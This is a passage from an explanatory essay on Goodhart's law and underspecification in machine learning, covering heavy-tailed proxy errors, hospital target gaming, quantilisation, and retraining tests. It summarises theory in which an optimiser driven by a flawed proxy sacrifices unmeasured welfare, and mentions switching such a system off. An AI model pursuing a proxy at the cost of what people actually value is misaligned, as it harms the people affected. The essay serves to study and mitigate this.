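At a threshold of 1.1 the proxy is nearly perfect, because every good video passes and almost no worthless one does. To pass a threshold of 11, a good video needs an error of 10 and a worthless one an error of 11. With this distribution, errors of 11 are almost as common as errors of 10, so a very high score hardly distinguishes good videos from worthless ones. If the errors were normally distributed, an error of 11 would be vastly rarer than an error of 10, and a very high score would distinguish them well.

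A team that tested this proxy on a random sample of 1,000 videos would probably miss the problem. The service could still run into it when picking the highest-scoring videos out of many millions.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves results of this kind for several distributions. The table shows what happens as selection becomes stricter. A power law is a distribution whose density falls as a power of $x$, such as $x^{-\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ means a heavier tail.

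| Goal | Error | Result of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Goal keeps rising; its correlation with the proxy falls very slowly to zero |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Goal rises and then levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Goal rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail than the goal's | Correlation approaches 1 |
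| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail than the goal's | Correlation turns negative, then shrinks towards zero |

All five results assume that the error is independent of the goal. The power-law results also require exponents above 3, so that the variances are finite, and the proof for the uniform goal excludes an exponent of exactly 4 for technical reasons. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "weak Goodhart's law" for cases where further optimisation is useless and "strong Goodhart's law" for cases where it does harm. A heavy-tailed proxy can still be a good one, because the goal may have a heavier tail than the error. Facebook's post scores, a few of which reached a billion, probably had a heavy tail, and much of that tail may have been error, since the company was trying to demote some of those posts.

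As a rule of thumb, El-Mhamdi and Hoang also warn against selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and goal. By this rule, a team with a correlation of 0.9 should keep about the top half of the candidates, and it would need a correlation of 0.99995 to select the top 1% safely. The rule fits a bounded goal with a power-law error, but it is much too strict in general. In the normal example, the correlation was only 0.71, and picking the candidate with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 still helped. In one of their calculations, where the error followed a power law but the goal had a tail of its own, selection became harmful only at around the top one in four million.

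In practice, few teams know what kind of tail their errors have. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) lists the prevalence of heavy tails in real applications as a subject for future research.

### When the error depends on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They begin with a goal and an error that are jointly normal, centred on zero, and may be correlated. The expected goal at a given score is then

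$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Cov}(G, \xi)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(\xi) + 2\,\text{Cov}(G, \xi)},$$

and the same multiple of $m$ applies, for large $m$, to all candidates scoring above $m$. On the condition that $\text{Var}(G) > \text{Var}(\xi)$, they show that the goal rises without limit as the proxy does, even though the correlation among the selected candidates falls to zero. They call this the benign Goodhart's law and conclude that with light tails, dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect.

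The condition on the variances is essential to that conclusion. In the news app, clicks were $r + s$ and the goal was $r - 0.5s$, where $r$ is relevance and $s$ is sensationalism, so the error is $1.5s$. Past launches changed $r$ with a variance of 0.01 and $s$ with a variance of 0.04. The goal's variance is then 0.02, the error's is 0.09 and their covariance is −0.03. If the launches followed bell curves, the multiple would be

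$$\frac{0.02 - 0.03}{0.02 + 0.09 - 0.06} = -0.2.$$

Every extra unit of clicks gained by selecting launches would cost readers 0.2 units of the goal on average. No heavy tail is involved, and the harm begins with the mildest selection. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The goal rises with the proxy whenever the numerator is positive.)

Their second case is a single constructed example, not a general theorem. The goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be largest when the goal is close to zero. Optimising the proxy harder drives the expected goal towards zero, its lowest possible value. The goal eventually falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a heavier tail is not always worse when error and goal are linked. If the smallest possible error is 1, candidates scoring above 100 on the proxy have an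 expected goal of about 0.0001 when the tail exponent is 3, and about 0.000001 when it is 4, which gives a lighter tail. With a lighter tail, only the very worst candidates can produce an error that large.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that optimising a proxy can do unlimited damage when its error depends on the goal. In their worst case, the goal's value is never above zero and can be arbitrarily negative. The error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal's value is lower. As selection on the proxy tightens, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Checking only the mean and variance of the errors would not reveal this problem.

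El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose suggestions gradually shift what the user wants. The proxy correctly estimated the user's original taste but underestimated how easily exposure would change it. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the algorithm with the highest proxy score, 61,099, gave a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best candidate gave 56,539. The simulation shows that a proxy can correlate well with the intended goal and still select a very poor algorithm, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems.

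### When the proxy leaves something out

The models so far treat the error as random. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that has no random error but omits some of what people care about. In the model, the world has $L$ attributes and people's welfare rises with each of them, but the proxy includes only some. A resource constraint prevents all $L$ attributes from rising together indefinitely.

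Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers can measure revenue and engagement quality, so the proxy is the sum of those two.

Suppose the service starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. The proxy, the sum of the first two, is 2, and welfare, the sum of all four, is 16. The optimiser shifts resources towards the two attributes the proxy measures. When all four are at 5, the proxy is 10 and welfare is 20, its highest possible value. If the optimiser continues until the first two are at 7 and the others at 1, the proxy rises to 14 and welfare falls back to 16. When diversity and well-being reach zero, the proxy and welfare are both about 14.1, so this last step raises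 the proxy by only about 0.1 and lowers welfare by almost 2.

In this example, the squares keep the omitted attributes from going below zero, because negative values would also use up resources. The general theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources for another. It also assumes that, for any level of welfare, the feasible states with at least that much welfare form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, as tends to happen when each attribute has diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, for any level of welfare, optimising the proxy to its limit leaves welfare below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

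The theorem holds for any optimisation algorithm and any choice of attributes, as long as the designers leave at least one out. It describes the result of unlimited optimisation but doesn't identify the point at which the decline begins. As the example shows, a team that stops at a moderate proxy value may do very well.

### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

People can also improve a proxy score by changing what they record or by moving effort from unmeasured work to measured work. Both happened in England's National Health Service (NHS) in the early 2000s. From 2001 the government published a star rating for each hospital trust (the body that runs one or more hospitals), based largely on targets. Managers who missed their targets could be publicly shamed or lose their jobs. One target was based on how many patients emergency departments dealt with in under four hours.

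*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared official results with surveys of patients. In 2002/03, according to official figures, 139 of 158 acute hospital trusts saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients reported being seen that quickly. (Thomas and Uminsky simplify this to 90% against 69%.) Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure 77%. Patients may misremember their waits, but memory alone is unlikely to explain a gap of around 20 points, and auditors also found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded the times.

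Some hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while their performance was being measured. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until emergency staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which could leave no ambulance free for the next emergency. To meet a separate target for admitting patients to a bed within 12 hours, staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some response times to under eight minutes, the limit for life-threatening calls.

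One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Clinical incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The hospital could meet the target this way without falsifying records. Like the optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, it took resources from an attribute that the proxy omitted.

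The targets may nevertheless have done more good than harm. The share of patients who reported being seen within four hours rose by 8 percentage points in two years, and the National Audit Office found that shorter waits had increased patients' satisfaction. At the end of March 2003, virtually no one in England was recorded as waiting over a year for a planned admission, while the shares in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, were 10%, 16% and 22%. In 2006 Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine or how much gaming had offset it. Bevan later argued in a *BMJ* debate piece, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), that the targets had brought real improvements in care. The health writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by Bevan's university, the London School of Economics, agreed that waiting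 times fell "sharply and steadily".

### Stopping early

Stopping early helps when the goal rises at first and then falls, as it does with extremal failures, omitted attributes and some heavy-tailed errors. It doesn't help with ordinary regressional error, where examining 10 candidates instead of 1,000 would cut the expected goal from 2.3 to 1.1. It can't help the news app either, because each punchier headline is harmful from the start.

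The main difficulty is knowing when to stop, because the proxy keeps rising after the goal has peaked. The team therefore needs a separate measure of the goal, even a slow or expensive one. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content, a team could not tell from session length that users' benefit had peaked. A team can raise the proxy in steps and measure the goal after each one, but this works only if the harm appears soon enough for those measurements to detect it.

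Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, if an optimiser might destroy a great deal of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, a human's only safe choice is to switch it off at once, which gains nothing. They therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise the proxy. Under this assumption, and with diminishing returns, small improvements in the proxy are sure to increase welfare if the proxy includes the attributes that matter most at that moment, relative to the resources they use. As those attributes change, the human has to replace the proxy with one based on whatever now matters most. The guarantee holds only if people revise the proxy often enough to keep up with the system's changes to the world.

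Another of their solutions is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in welfare. They admit that this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown. In practice, a team can set limits on the few it knows about, such as a minimum number of follow-up appointments.

### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilisation picks a random option from, say, the top 1% of some trusted set of ordinary options, rather than the highest-scoring option. This might work because, as *Embedded Agency* observes, typical outputs avoid extremal failures and optimising too hard pushes outputs out of the typical range.

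Choosing at random from the top-scoring 1% of plans, instead of taking the highest-scoring one, limits the expected harm from a flawed proxy. Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans that staff would ordinarily propose is disastrous in a way the proxy doesn't detect. In the worst case, all the disastrous plans have the highest scores, and a maximiser is certain to choose one. But they make up only 1% of the top 1%, so a random choice from that group is disastrous at most 1% of the time. In general, choosing at random from the top fraction $q$ multiplies the expected harm by at most $1/q$, compared with choosing at random from all the plans.

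In the video example, a random choice from the top 10% would be good 99.7% of the time, compared with 57% for a random choice from the videos scoring above 11. But when the errors are harmless, choosing randomly from the top candidates performs worse than choosing the one with the highest score. With normally distributed errors and 1,000 candidates, a random pick from the top 1% has an expected goal value of about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the top scorer.

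Thomas and Uminsky mention this loss. They also note that the method depends on knowing what a safe set of options looks like. If most of the news app's ordinary launches are sensational, a random choice from the most-clicked ones will usually be sensational too. Spammers can also flood a service with high-scoring posts until those posts fill the top 1%. Quantilisation therefore mainly protects against extremal failures, and the strength of its guarantee depends on how good the ordinary options are.

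### Several metrics at once

Combining metrics can reduce regressional error. If the team in the normal example averages four measures whose errors are independent and each have a variance of 1, the error's variance drops to 0.25, and the expected goal of the best of 1,000 candidates rises from 2.3 to 2.9. Averaging does not reduce error that the measures share. For example, a sensational headline could raise clicks, comments and shares together. Majka and El-Mhamdi think combining proxies might be key to making them robust but leave it to future work.

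Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics without combining them into a single score, because separate metrics give a fuller picture and are harder to game. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring, and SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company that measured performance over three time horizons. Neither example includes evidence that gaming declined.

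A training algorithm needs a single rule for comparing models, so a slate of metrics can't simply replace its loss. But a team can optimise one metric and use the others to check the result. This also corrects the disappointment in the normal example, because a second measure whose error is independent of the first measure's error would give an unbiased estimate of the winner's true value. This works only until the team starts choosing candidates by the second measure too.

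Adding metrics to a proxy helps by covering some of the attributes it omitted. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies whether the proxy includes two of four attributes or three, so a longer list of metrics doesn't make unlimited optimisation safe.

### Qualitative evidence and the people affected

A team can only add a metric for something it has already noticed. Thomas and Uminsky therefore want to combine metrics with qualitative accounts, such as interviews with users. They quote Chris Wiggins, chief data scientist at the *New York Times*, who argues that nobody can know in advance everything users will experience, so nobody can know which metrics would capture it. Qualitative accounts are most useful for finding omitted attributes and causal failures, which may not appear in any existing metric, but they can't correct small random errors across millions of posts.

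The English hospitals provide some evidence for this remedy. Bevan and Hood report that physical inspections uncovered some of the gaming, and that nursing home inspectors in America and Australia rarely leave without a useful tip-off from staff. They recommend more face-to-face scrutiny, proper data audits and some randomness in what inspectors check and when, just as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is on. These measures directly address the adversarial mechanism, and Bevan and Hood expect them to reduce gaming but not end it. They base this expectation on institutional analysis and Soviet history rather than a trial.

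Thomas and Uminsky's last recommendation is to involve the people a system will affect, starting when the team designs the metrics. Before anyone set a target for new appointments, eye patients could have told the hospital that follow-up appointments mattered. Involving affected people can correct the goal as well as the proxy, which careful statistics cannot do, but it does not address heavy-tailed errors.

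Thomas and Uminsky call their framework evidence-based, but most of their evidence shows metrics failing. They don't compare teams that consulted the people affected with teams that didn't, so we don't know how much consultation helps. Their advice is also in tension with Bevan and Hood's, because some of the people who help design a metric will be able to game it. Bevan and Hood's compromise is to publish how the assessment works and what it found, but not exactly what it will measure next.

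## Why a good test score does not settle which model you get

Even with a good label and a sensible limit on optimisation, a team may not know which model its pipeline will return. The hospital's models A and B, trained on perfect assessments of need, had the same held-out error, but only model A worked at the new clinic. The arithmetic is easiest to see in a model with two inputs.

### Two identical inputs

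Let the label be $y = x_1$, and give the model a second input, $x_2$, that equals $x_1$ in every training example. The model is

$$f = w x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2.$$

Since the inputs are equal, $f = x_1$ whatever the value of $w$. The held-out error is zero for $w = 1$, for $w = 0$ and for $w = -5$. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because $x_1 = x_2$ in every new example too.

Now suppose that in use $x_2$ becomes independent of $x_1$, and that both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model's mistake is $f - y = (1-w)(x_2 - x_1)$. The difference $x_2 - x_1$ has a variance of 2, so the expected squared error is

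$$2(1-w)^2.$$

The error is still zero when $w = 1$, but it is 0.5 when $w = 0.5$ and 2 when $w = 0$. An error of 2 is twice that of a model that always outputs zero.

The starting weights determine which of these models the team gets. Suppose the model is $ax_1 + bx_2$ and is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Because the two inputs are identical in training, both weights get the same adjustments, so $a - b$ never changes, and training stops when $a + b = 1$. A run that starts at $a = 0.3$ and $b = -0.1$ ends at 0.7 and 0.3, and its error in use is 0.18. A second run that differs only in its random seed, and so starts with those two values swapped, ends at 0.3 and 0.7. Its error in use is 0.98, hardly better than always answering zero.

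If the team added a small penalty on $a^2 + b^2$ to the loss, every run would end very close to $a = b = 0.5$, with an error in use of about 0.5. This would remove the variation between runs, but the model would still be wrong, because the penalty pushes the weights towards equal values regardless of which input matters.

### The set of near-optimal predictors

D'Amour and colleagues state the problem in general terms. A pipeline chooses a predictor $f$ from some class $\mathcal{F}$, and $R_P(f)$ is its risk, meaning its expected error on the training distribution $P$. They write $\mathcal{F}^*$ for the set of predictors in $\mathcal{F}$ with near-optimal risk. With a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, that is

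$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon \}.$$

The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of $\mathcal{F}^*$.

The members are predictors rather than settings of the weights, because different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, swapping two hidden units of a neural network along with their connections rearranges many of the weights but leaves every output unchanged. The tolerance is needed because exact ties are rare. If $x_2$ were $x_1$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, then $w = 1$ would be the only perfect choice, but $w = 0$ would have an error of only 0.0001, which most teams would treat as a tie.

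The paper uses this definition to make two claims. The first is that underspecification is a key obstacle to training models that reliably behave as expected in use. A pipeline that checks only held-out performance chooses arbitrarily from $\mathcal{F}^*$, so a team can't count on getting a good predictor even if the set contains one. D'Amour and Heller note that even the hardware can affect the choice. The second claim is that underspecification is ubiquitous in modern machine learning. The first claim follows almost by logic if members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ behave differently in use, but the second needs evidence from many systems.

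In the preprint's abstract, D'Amour and colleagues called underspecification common in modern pipelines "such as those based on deep learning". In the 2022 journal version, they instead attributed it to pipelines that mainly validate predictors on held-out data from the training distribution. The later wording seems better, since the two-input model is underspecified even though it uses no deep learning.

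### Ink marks and structural conflict

Dermatologists often mark suspicious moles with surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) examined how these marks affected a neural network for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The network was already approved as a medical device in Europe. The study used three sets of pictures of 130 lesions each: unmarked, marked, and cropped to remove the marks. Ink raised the network's melanoma scores, and the share of benign moles it classed correctly fell from 84% to 46%. With the marks cropped out, the share was 97%.

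D'Amour and colleagues use these marks as an example of structural conflict. A doctor who marks a mole may know things that the picture doesn't show, such as how fast the mole has grown. The mark then adds information about the diagnosis, so a model must use it to get the best held-out score. But the model is meant to help doctors reach a diagnosis, so they will use it before they have made the judgement that the marks recorded.

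A small change to the two-input model reproduces the conflict. Let $y = x_1 + u$, where $x_1$ is what the lesion's appearance reveals and $u$ is what only the doctor knows, independent of $x_1$ and with a variance of 0.25. In the training data the ink mark records the doctor's knowledge, so $x_2 = u$. The best predictor is $x_1 + x_2$, which has no error, while a predictor that ignores the ink has an error of 0.25. There is only one best pair of weights this time, so training will find it from any starting point, and fifty retrained models would all rely on the ink. If the marks later vary just as much but are unrelated to the diagnosis, the predictor that relies on them has an error of 0.5, while the one that ignores them still has an error of 0.25.

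Under a structural conflict, no model in $\mathcal{F}^*$ behaves properly in use. When underspecification does harm, some models in the set behave properly and others don't. Retrained models therefore tend to share a defect when the conflict is structural, and to differ from one another when the problem is underspecification.

If retrained models get similar held-out scores but behave differently in use, the score has not settled the behaviour that matters. A defect shared by all the models is less conclusive, because it could come from structural conflict or from a part of the pipeline that leads to the same solution each time, such as the penalty that always produced $a = b = 0.5$. To rule out the pipeline as the cause, the team would have to search for a model that scores just as well without the defect.

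This uncertainty applies to the ink marks too. Winkler and colleagues tested one trained network. Their result shows that ink affected that network's answers, but not that every high-scoring network would rely on ink. If the lesion itself gives all the information that the mark does, a network that ignored the ink could have scored just as well, and this would be an example of underspecification. Doctors plausibly knew more than the pictures showed, but nobody has measured how much more.

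A team facing structural conflict has to remove the misleading input or accept a lower held-out score, whereas a team facing underspecification can keep its score and add a requirement that distinguishes the good predictors from the rest.

### Three epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues support the claim about reliability with three simple cases, one simulated, one theoretical and one based on real medical data. The simulated case is a forecast of an epidemic. It uses a standard model that divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$):

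$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{IS}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{IS}{N} - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and $D$ is the average number of days they remain infectious. The researchers generated their data from these same equations, so the model's form was exactly right. The pipeline only had to estimate $\beta$ and $D$ from the number of people infected in the early days.

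Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N \approx 1$ and the second equation becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I.$$

Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long an infection lasts. The early data determine only this difference, so a growth rate of 0.1 a day fits both a disease that spreads very fast but lasts a day and one that spreads slowly but lasts almost three weeks.

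The two diseases lead to very different peaks. Dividing the second equation by the first gives $dI/dS = -1 + N/(R_0 S)$, where $R_0 = \beta D$ is the average number of people whom one case infects at the start. Starting from $S \approx N$ and $I \approx 0$, this integrates to

$$\frac{I}{N} = 1 - \frac{S}{N} + \frac{1}{R_0}\ln\frac{S}{N}.$$

Infections stop rising when $S/N = 1/R_0$, so the largest share of the population infected at one time is

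$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}.$$

The table applies this to a city of a million people that starts with 10 cases.

| $\beta$ | $D$ (days) | $R_0$ | Infected on day 20 | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | about 74 | 0.4%, or about 4,000 people |
| 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | about 74 | 6%, or about 63,000 people |
| 0.15 | 20 | 3 | about 74 | 30%, or about 300,000 people |

All three models match the first three weeks, yet a health department would plan very differently for 4,000 patients than for 300,000. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the parameters' starting values. Drawing those values from a different distribution changed the range of predicted peaks.

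The curves separate as people become immune, but by then much of the time for planning has passed. Doctors could resolve the ambiguity sooner by following a few dozen patients to see how long they stay infectious. If patients stay infectious for five days, $\beta$ must be 0.3. Early case counts don't contain this information, however accurate they are.

Statisticians have long said that such data fail to identify the parameters, and the example might not be new to an epidemiologist. But it shows that underspecification doesn't require a flawed model or bad data. $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains the true parameters, along with many others that fit the data equally well but give the wrong forecast.

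### Equal risk with different weak points

The theoretical case is closer to neural networks, which often have more weights than training examples, so that many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. D'Amour and colleagues analyse a simplified network called a random feature model:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x).$$

The function $\sigma$ is simple and non-linear. The computer draws the vectors $w_j$ at random and leaves them fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights $a_j$. Two runs with different seeds therefore use different random features.

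When there are many inputs, features and examples, two such runs produce predictors with practically the same risk on the training distribution. But the researchers show that a small shift in the average input, chosen to exploit one predictor's errors, can triple that predictor's risk while barely changing the other's.

A simpler calculation gives the idea. Let $x$ have 10,000 independent entries, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that one predictor's error is $u \cdot x$ for some fixed vector $u$. Its risk is $|u|^2$. A second predictor has the error $v \cdot x$, where $v$ is as long as $u$ but points in an unrelated direction, so its risk is the same. Now add to every input a shift $s$ of length $\sqrt{2}$ in the direction of $u$. This is small, since a typical input has a length of about 100. The first predictor's risk becomes

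$$|u|^2 + (u \cdot s)^2 = |u|^2 + 2|u|^2 = 3|u|^2.$$

Two random directions in a space with 10,000 dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, so $(v \cdot s)^2$ is tiny, and the second predictor's risk typically rises by about 0.02%.

In practice, predictors trained on the same examples also share some errors, and a shift in that direction would hurt both. The result also depends on choosing the shift to target one predictor, because a shift in a random direction would hardly affect either. The theory therefore proves that predictors with equal risk can have different weak points, but it doesn't show that ordinary changes, such as a new clinic or camera, will hit them.

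### Genetic scores for eye pressure

The third case is a change of population, which matters in medicine. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from many genetic variants, usually by adding a weighted contribution from each one. Researchers have often found that these scores work less well outside the population in which they were developed.

People inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so many variants are almost perfectly correlated, and it is hard to tell which one in a group affects the trait. Researchers commonly sort the variants into clusters and keep one representative of each. The choice of representative makes little difference within the population that supplied the data, but the correlations can be weaker in another population. Suppose the correlation between a representative and the variant that affects the trait is 0.98 in one population and 0.6 in another. The representative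 captures 96% of that variant's contribution in the first population (0.98²) but only 36% in the second (0.6²).

D'Amour and colleagues tested this with data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They built 1,000 predictors of the pressure inside the eye, each with different representatives. The predictors performed about equally well on held-out British participants but varied far more on non-British participants. For one predictor, they chose the representatives using the standard rule in PLINK, a popular genetics program. It did slightly better than the predictors with randomly chosen representatives on British data, but no better on non-British data.

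The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, on a scale where 1 would mean that the predictors came in the same order in both groups and 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated. If both sets of results followed bell curves, the predictor that came first out of 1,000 on the British data would typically come around 325th on the non-British data, compared with around 500th for a predictor picked at random.

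The correlation is weak partly because the British results were so similar. The ranking of nearly tied predictors is largely due to chance, and part of the spread in the other group may also be sampling noise. But a team choosing among well-trained candidates usually faces similar near-ties. Held-out scores can still help reject bad predictors, since a predictor with no relation to eye pressure would fail in both groups.

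This case is the most persuasive of the three about what happens in practice, because the researchers did not choose the equations or the shift to produce the effect. But it covers only one trait in one database, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for other scores.

### Earlier statements of the idea

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman described what he called the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Breiman considered choosing five of 30 variables for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and he observed that many of them usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. He had also run essentially the same experiment as changing the seed, two decades earlier, by training a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights.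 He found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

Breiman was mainly concerned with explanation. If a dozen equations fit equally well and each uses different variables, a researcher shouldn't rely on just one to conclude which variables matter. Later researchers studied the whole set of near-optimal models, which they called a Rashomon set, and others measured how often such models give different predictions for the same person. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that this work is the closest to theirs.

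In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. A model could therefore classify by shape, by counting white pixels or by location. All three rules work on held-out pictures of the same kind, so a good score on an ordinary test doesn't show which one the model learned. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the researchers moved the objects.

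They use the term "shortcuts" for rules like these, which succeed on held-out data but fail under different conditions. They also point out that a convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because it applies the same small filters across the whole picture. The examples support the warning about retraining, because if an architecture strongly favours location, networks trained from many seeds may all learn to use it, even though a rule based on shape would have scored just as well.

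The word "shortcut" is used for both underspecification and structural conflict. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combine this with how common pneumonia was there. When the lungs alone leave the diagnosis uncertain, knowing the hospital improves predictions on data from the same hospitals. A model that ignored it would score worse, so this is at least partly a structural conflict. In the stars and moons example, by contrast, a model can use the shape rule instead of the shortcut without scoring worse.

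One of D'Amour and colleagues' main contributions was to separate these two causes. They also examined whole pipelines, including practices such as stopping training early, whereas much earlier theory had studied the mathematical landscape of possible weights. They showed in medical, image and language models that changing only the random seed could produce predictors that behave differently. Breiman had made the underlying observation, but his readers could treat it as a problem for people who interpret models. After the 2020 paper, people who only deploy models could not ignore the problem as easily.

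### Is it ubiquitous?

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues from a formal account of underspecification that, without further assumptions, performance on data from the training distribution is not a reliable way to select models for shifted data. Other researchers had suggested that it is. Both views can be right about different comparisons. A model with 95% accuracy will often beat one with 70% in a new setting as well, but accuracy is little help in choosing between two models that both have 95%.

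The same paper observes that the usual practice of training a single model hides underspecification. A team that trains only one model has nothing to compare it with.

The best evidence for qualifying the word "ubiquitous" in these early studies comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that occur in real applications. *WILDS* compared how much test scores varied across repeated training runs, both on familiar data and on shifted data. The average standard deviation was 2.0% on familiar data and 2.6% on shifted data, excluding two datasets whose shifted scores come from smaller groups and so vary more anyway. The paper described these as comparable and raised the question of when underspecification, as others had reported it, would be more of an issue.

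A possible reason for the small difference is that *WILDS* provides training data from several sources, such as different hospitals, and a separate set of shifted data for selecting models. Both give the pipeline information that a plain held-out test lacks, so a smaller spread would follow from the argument of D'Amour and colleagues. The result still counts against assuming that every pipeline has a serious problem. It does not show whether models with similar average accuracy make the same mistakes, since two models can each be wrong about a different 10% of patients.

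## Testing a pipeline for underspecification

A team can test whether its pipeline could have returned a very different model by training the model again several times and looking for differences that don't show up in the held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues developed this into a protocol and tested it on image, medical and language models. Their results are for models from 2020 or earlier, but the protocol works for any pipeline that a team has the resources to run more than once.

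### Retrain, compare, stress

The team first retrains the model several times, changing only something that shouldn't matter, usually the random seed. It then confirms that the held-out scores are nearly equal, so that all the models count as near-optimal predictors. (If a retrained model is clearly worse, the ordinary held-out test already shows it.) Finally, the team runs stress tests on all the models.

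Suppose the hospital retrains its model twenty times on the perfect assessments of need, and every version has a held-out error between 5.8% and 6.2%. At the clinic across town, the best version finds 70 of every 100 patients who need help and the worst finds 20. D'Amour and colleagues would check three things before attributing this gap to underspecification.

The team can compare the spread in stress-test results with the spread in held-out scores or with the gap between rival designs. Here the spread is 50 points at the clinic and 0.4 at the hospital. The team can also check whether the held-out score predicts the stress-test result. If the versions with 5.8% error were reliably the best at the clinic, the team could pick those, and its idea of "nearly equal" was too loose. Finally, the team can check whether the models differ systematically or only by chance. If it had tested them on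 only ten clinic patients, some versions would have looked much better than others by luck.

Changing the random seed produces only a few of the models that a pipeline could return. D'Amour and colleagues therefore call this test conservative, meaning that it can detect underspecification but will understate how much there is.

### Three kinds of stress test

A stratified test splits the ordinary test data into groups and scores the model on each one separately. The hospital could compare the error rate for patients who speak little English with the rate for everyone else. The test needs no new data beyond a record of who belongs to which group.

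In a shifted test, the team measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a known way. The team can collect new data, such as the clinic's records in the hospital's case, or alter existing data, for example by blurring photographs.

A contrastive test compares a model's outputs on matched versions of the same case. The hospital could take one patient's record, delete the repeat blood tests while keeping the latest results, and see whether the predicted need changes. This can reveal effects that an average would miss. If deleting the tests raised half the patients' scores and lowered the rest, overall accuracy might stay the same even though the model relied heavily on the number of tests.

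### Photographs and corrupted photographs

The first cases use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a much larger model already trained on 300 million images, by continuing its training on ImageNet. They did this in 30 separate runs, which differed in their seeds and in how the new weights were initialised.

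They then tested the models on shifted data. ImageNet-C contains the original test photographs with artificial damage such as pixelation, here at its strongest setting. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between retrained models, both in percentage points.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
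|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

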